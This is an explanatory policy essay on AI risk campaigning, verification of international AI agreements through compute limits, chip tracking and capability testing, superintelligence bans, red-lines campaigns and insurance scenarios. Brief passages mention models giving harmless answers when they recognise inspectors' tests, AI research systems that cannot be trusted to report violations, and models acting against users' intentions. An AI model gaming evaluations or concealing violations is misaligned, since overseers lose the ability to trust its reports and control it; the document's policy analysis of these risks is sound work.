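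Voters were as willing to punish a company for a rogue AI system as for the death of a child. A liability law that first covered chatbots could apparently expand to larger accidents without losing much support. This is consistent with the Engagious research, in which some participants wanted safety tests and a kill switch even though they did not fear catastrophe.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the effort could stop at age limits or parental controls for chatbots, which would satisfy worried parents but do nothing about a model that could help design a weapon. They also warn that companies could portray the campaign as a moral panic. They argue that campaigners must deliberately connect each everyday harm to broader rules, but they have not tested whether voters would follow that connection.

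People who prefer to lead with extinction can also point out that liability would not work after extinction, because no one would be left to sue. Many of them want governments to stop the development of superintelligence before any harm occurs. A worker who joined the coalition to save her job might not support that, and if advocates have talked only about jobs and children for years, they will have given her no reason to accept the drawbacks.

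On this view, a campaign has to make the argument about extinction eventually, so it might as well start now. The Harvard event suggests that some newcomers will listen, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that the argument would not harm other causes. But a campaign cannot give millions of people an hour with a book's author, and the poll that Jain describes shows that belief in the risk can do little by itself to change a voter's priorities.

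The best message probably depends on the measure. Safety tests, incident reports and liability would not require most voters to give up anything they would notice, and people already support them for many different reasons. A coalition built on concern about jobs and children could plausibly get those passed. A pause or a treaty with China would require voters to give up some of the benefits of AI and risk falling behind, and no test so far gives much reason to think that worry about jobs or chatbots would persuade them to do that. Engagious came closest to winning support for such a measure, by telling people about a real event, but it asked them to support a kill switch for use in a crisis, not a halt to development.

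## Giving an agreement something definite to limit

Nuclear negotiators limited things that someone could detect or count, such as test explosions, missile launchers, warheads, and the plutonium and enriched uranium that warheads need, rather than the risk of war itself. Two governments could disagree about how close they were to war and still agree on whether a missile was in its silo. People who want an agreement on AI have proposed several things it could limit, but none is as easy to count as a missile.

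### What nuclear inspectors could check

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how governments checked compliance with each kind of limit. A nuclear explosion sends out acoustic waves and releases particles into the air, so a network of 300 sensor stations can detect a test, and analysts can infer where it happened. Countries without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it, and inspectors then measure it and watch the sites. The missile limits of 1972 relied on satellites, but under several later treaties the United States and the Soviet Union also told each other the number, types and locations of their missiles and sent inspectors to check.

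Checking a single clause of a treaty could require new equipment. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, a long-range missile that looked identical from the outside, so a base could have kept its SS-20s and called them SS-25s. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts solved this by developing equipment to measure the neutrons coming from a missile. The readings differed because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Inspectors could tell the two apart without dismantling anything, and nobody had to agree on how dangerous an SS-20 was.

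Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification system for each kind of treaty. Those systems caught the few known serious attempts at cheating. Some earlier systems did worse. IAEA inspectors at first concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. None of the weapons programs they missed had produced a bomb before it was discovered or abandoned, but Iraq came close, and governments then greatly strengthened the inspections.

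Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent of the neutron reading. Researchers cannot yet examine a model and produce evidence of future harm that experts everywhere would accept. However, the chips used to train and run the model are physical objects.

### Computing power

Training one of the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, in buildings that use a lot of electricity and cooling. Many proposals for an AI agreement therefore limit computing power, measured by the number of operations in a training run, the speed of a group of chips, or both.

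*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks, which are to confirm that known data centers do what their owners say and that nobody has a hidden one. At a known data center, inspectors could use power meters to estimate how much computing was done and compare that with the training runs the company reported. A gap would suggest an unreported run, much as missing uranium suggests a secret use. The other methods are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying. These methods are largely independent, so a cheat who defeated one could still be caught by another.

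Most of this equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs could start with little preparation, but that states could probably evade the hardware methods until engineers have done much more work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic data center inspections as possible now, though they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In AI Frontiers, Felix Choussat argues that a slowdown need not wait for new technology, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That would be quicker, but each government would have to let its rival's auditors see its most valuable commercial secrets.

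Verification matters politically because leaders cite the lack of it as a reason not to act. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause too. The paper proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The record would be raw evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still have to work out whether that activity broke a rule.

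Hidden data centers are the harder problem, as secret nuclear sites once were. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data center of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-meter container. The estimate comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but a government that tried to conceal a data center might hide one with 10,000 chips or more.

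Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a maximum for a training run. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the lowest, at 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Two others allow a thousand times as many. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations per second, a hidden data center would reach these limits in roughly the following times:

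| Hidden H100 chips | Limit of 10²⁴ operations | Limit of 10²⁵ operations | Limit of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A government could break the strictest limit on computing power in a month with a data center that satellites would probably miss. To break the loosest limit within a year, it would need almost 100,000 chips, which are difficult to hide. A loose limit is much easier to enforce, but it only helps if dangerous models need more computing power than it allows. Better algorithms keep reducing the amount they need, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would make cheating easier.

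Governments could get around this by tracking every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible for now, because production depends on a few companies, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. But tracking new chips would not locate those already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

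*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that even with a limit on chips, AI would continue to improve through better data and algorithms. The paper considers how governments could check a ban on certain research. Such research should be easier to monitor because few people can advance the field at present, and they need computing power to test their ideas. But the paper also expects AI systems to take over research tasks, and inspectors cannot count on those systems to report violations.

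Baker is more optimistic about AI treaties than these problems might suggest. AI companies fear that inspectors would expose their secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He recommends developing inspection methods that protect private data, and starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly once they have the political will. The superpowers similarly accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. These examples show that governments have overcome comparable obstacles, but Baker notes that they currently give AI security a lower priority and would probably accept less cost and intrusion for it.

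### Measured capabilities

A limit on what a model can do addresses the danger more directly than a limit on chips. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. If the risk were unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and confirm the reduction with further tests before releasing the model on a large scale. Inspectors would check the test results. A government institute or an independent auditor could run the tests, but it would also have to confirm that the company was using the model it had submitted and was not hiding another.

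The INF Treaty also limited a capability by banning ground-launched missiles according to their range. But a missile's range stays much the same from one test flight to the next, while a model's score depends on the questions and on how hard the testers try. A dishonest developer might recognize the inspectors' questions and give harmless answers. Baker and colleagues say that existing tests of dangerous capabilities are limited. They also warn that inspectors could be certain that a model scored below the permitted maximum without knowing whether that made anyone safer.

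Test results also go out of date. A model that passes in March can gain new abilities from further training in April, so inspectors would have to test it again. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the whole process of developing and deploying advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can check. This would avoid relying on one test before release but would require more access to the companies.

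### Specific uses

An agreement could forbid particular uses of AI, however capable the model is. For example, Biden and Xi stated in Lima that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But inspectors would have trouble checking whether a person or a machine had made a decision. Baker and colleagues add that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military purposes, so a government might break such a rule without the thousands of chips that their methods are designed to monitor.

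People who work with a system or supply it are the most likely to notice a violation. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on AI, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that restricted domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the company refused to lift those restrictions. But a supplier can refuse only when the government needs its help, and a government with its own model could do as it liked.

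A ban on specific uses would probably go out of date more slowly than the alternatives. For example, a rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch will mean much the same in 2036 as it does today. But such a ban covers only the uses negotiators thought of, and it does little about a model that acts against its users' intentions.

### "Superintelligence" as a category

Some campaigners and legislators want to ban superintelligence, but they define it differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A British bill instead covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can subvert human authorities or make them ineffective, according to Pinsent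 Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

The first part of the American definition requires only that AI match people, whereas superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses them. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already break this rule, and a company could reply that they still fail at many ordinary tasks. Nobody can safely test for the second part, the ability to overthrow a government. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* calls the word "superintelligence" "nebulous".

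The American bill would assign the checking to a new cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. Human ability is a fairly stable standard, so legislators would not have to revise the definition whenever chips or algorithms improved. But an inspector could confirm that a system was superintelligent only after somebody had built it, which would be too late, so a ban needs an earlier warning sign. The British bill would restrict "precursors" to superintelligence, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies largely on limits on computing power, so it has the same difficulties as those limits.

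### The call for red lines

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

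The campaign gives ten examples of red lines but does not endorse any specific one, which probably made it easier to sign. Some are fairly precise, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Another would prohibit systems that can copy or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human permission. Negotiators would have to decide how much improvement is significant and whether a manager's general approval of an AI research project counts as permission.

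Global Call for AI Red Lines replies that scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together. It describes red lines as the lowest common denominator among states, because even rivals want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. The organizers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six subjects came up at each one, including loss of control, cyberattacks and the safety of children. This is encouraging, but people who agree that cyberattacks need a red line may still disagree about where to draw it.

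Red lines can also miss slow harm. The campaign's text warns of mass unemployment, but none of its ten examples would protect jobs. A treaty based on them would not forbid a company from replacing one translator, even if a thousand companies did the same. The organizers do recognize this problem for children, noting that harm to them can be cumulative and hard to see at first, and they want products monitored continuously after release.

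Governments have moved toward the campaign's position without meeting its deadline. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. Mandatory tests would be a step toward red lines, but governments would still have to decide which results disqualify a model. On November 24, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

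The organizers had also described a more modest route in which, by the end of 2026, the General Assembly could take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries could open talks on a treaty. Either step would start the process, whereas the call asks governments to have reached an agreement by then.

### The statement against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published the statement that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the other signatories included Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck, and the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatures. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter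 #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". This goes further than the 2023 extinction statement, which named a danger but did not ask for any measure against it. To people who fear losing the benefits of AI, the institute replies that AI tools could still help solve major problems without superintelligence.

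The conditions put the burden of proof on the companies, so a government would not need to show that superintelligence is dangerous before banning it. But the sentence does not define superintelligence or say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Experts disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe that, under a strict reading of "consensus", the ban might never end. Some signatories may want a permanent ban, while others may have in mind a pause of a few years. "Public buy-in" could mean a referendum, an act of Congress or a favorable poll. Bannon and Rice did not have to agree on any of these points to sign.

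Legislators in two countries have tried to turn the idea into law. The American bill would pause the development of advanced AI until the new agency had rules in place, and would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. Its sponsors, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, are both on the left, so it started with a narrower range of support than the statement had.

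In Britain, the Labour legislator Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Such bills rarely become law without government help. Sobel argues that his will still force ministers to confront the threat, and he wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 next year. He also belongs to a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who support binding regulation of the most powerful AI. More politicians seem willing to endorse regulation in general than this particular ban, though the difference between 125 and 70 may partly reflect timing.

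### Pricing disasters that have not happened

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests making AI risk more definite by asking insurers what particular disasters would cost. The idea comes from a US terrorism insurance program created after the September 11 attacks. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud computing provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies where the plane explodes and how quickly the cloud service recovers.

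Each insurer estimates its losses and works out how much it, other insurers and the government would have to pay. The Treasury receives the combined, anonymous results. Most insurers have had to take part since 2017. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. The terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI, and they think even rough estimates would help officials find precautions they could take now.

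They anticipate the objection that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off further disasters. They reply that a cyberattack or a bioweapon would do many of the same kinds of damage with or without AI, and that insurers already know how to estimate such damage. They also note that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001. They answer critics who fear that the exercise would spread panic by arguing that professional underwriters would give less weight to the least plausible stories.

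GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses for many customers at once, and that insurers' traditional methods of calculating risk will struggle to keep up with AI. Even so, it says insurers could offer coverage worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry works together. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, because all insurance pricing depends on data about past losses. Imaginary scenarios could partly make up for missing data, but a database would show whether estimates based on them were accurate.

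The exercise would not address the main disagreement about AI, because insurers would estimate the cost of a disaster but not its likelihood. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and someone who considers it a normal technology could accept the same estimate. Uncertainty about the cost was also not what stopped players from cooperating in the threshold experiments. Insurers would have trouble with slow harm too, since a translator who gradually loses her clients has no insured property to claim for. Trout (2024) notes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe any more than companies could.

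No government appears to have adopted the proposal for AI yet, although the US Treasury already has the staff and experience to try it. It should be easier to pass than a ban, since it would require paperwork from insurers and nothing from AI developers. For the same reason, it would not restrain anyone unless legislators used the figures to set rules or insurers used them to set prices.
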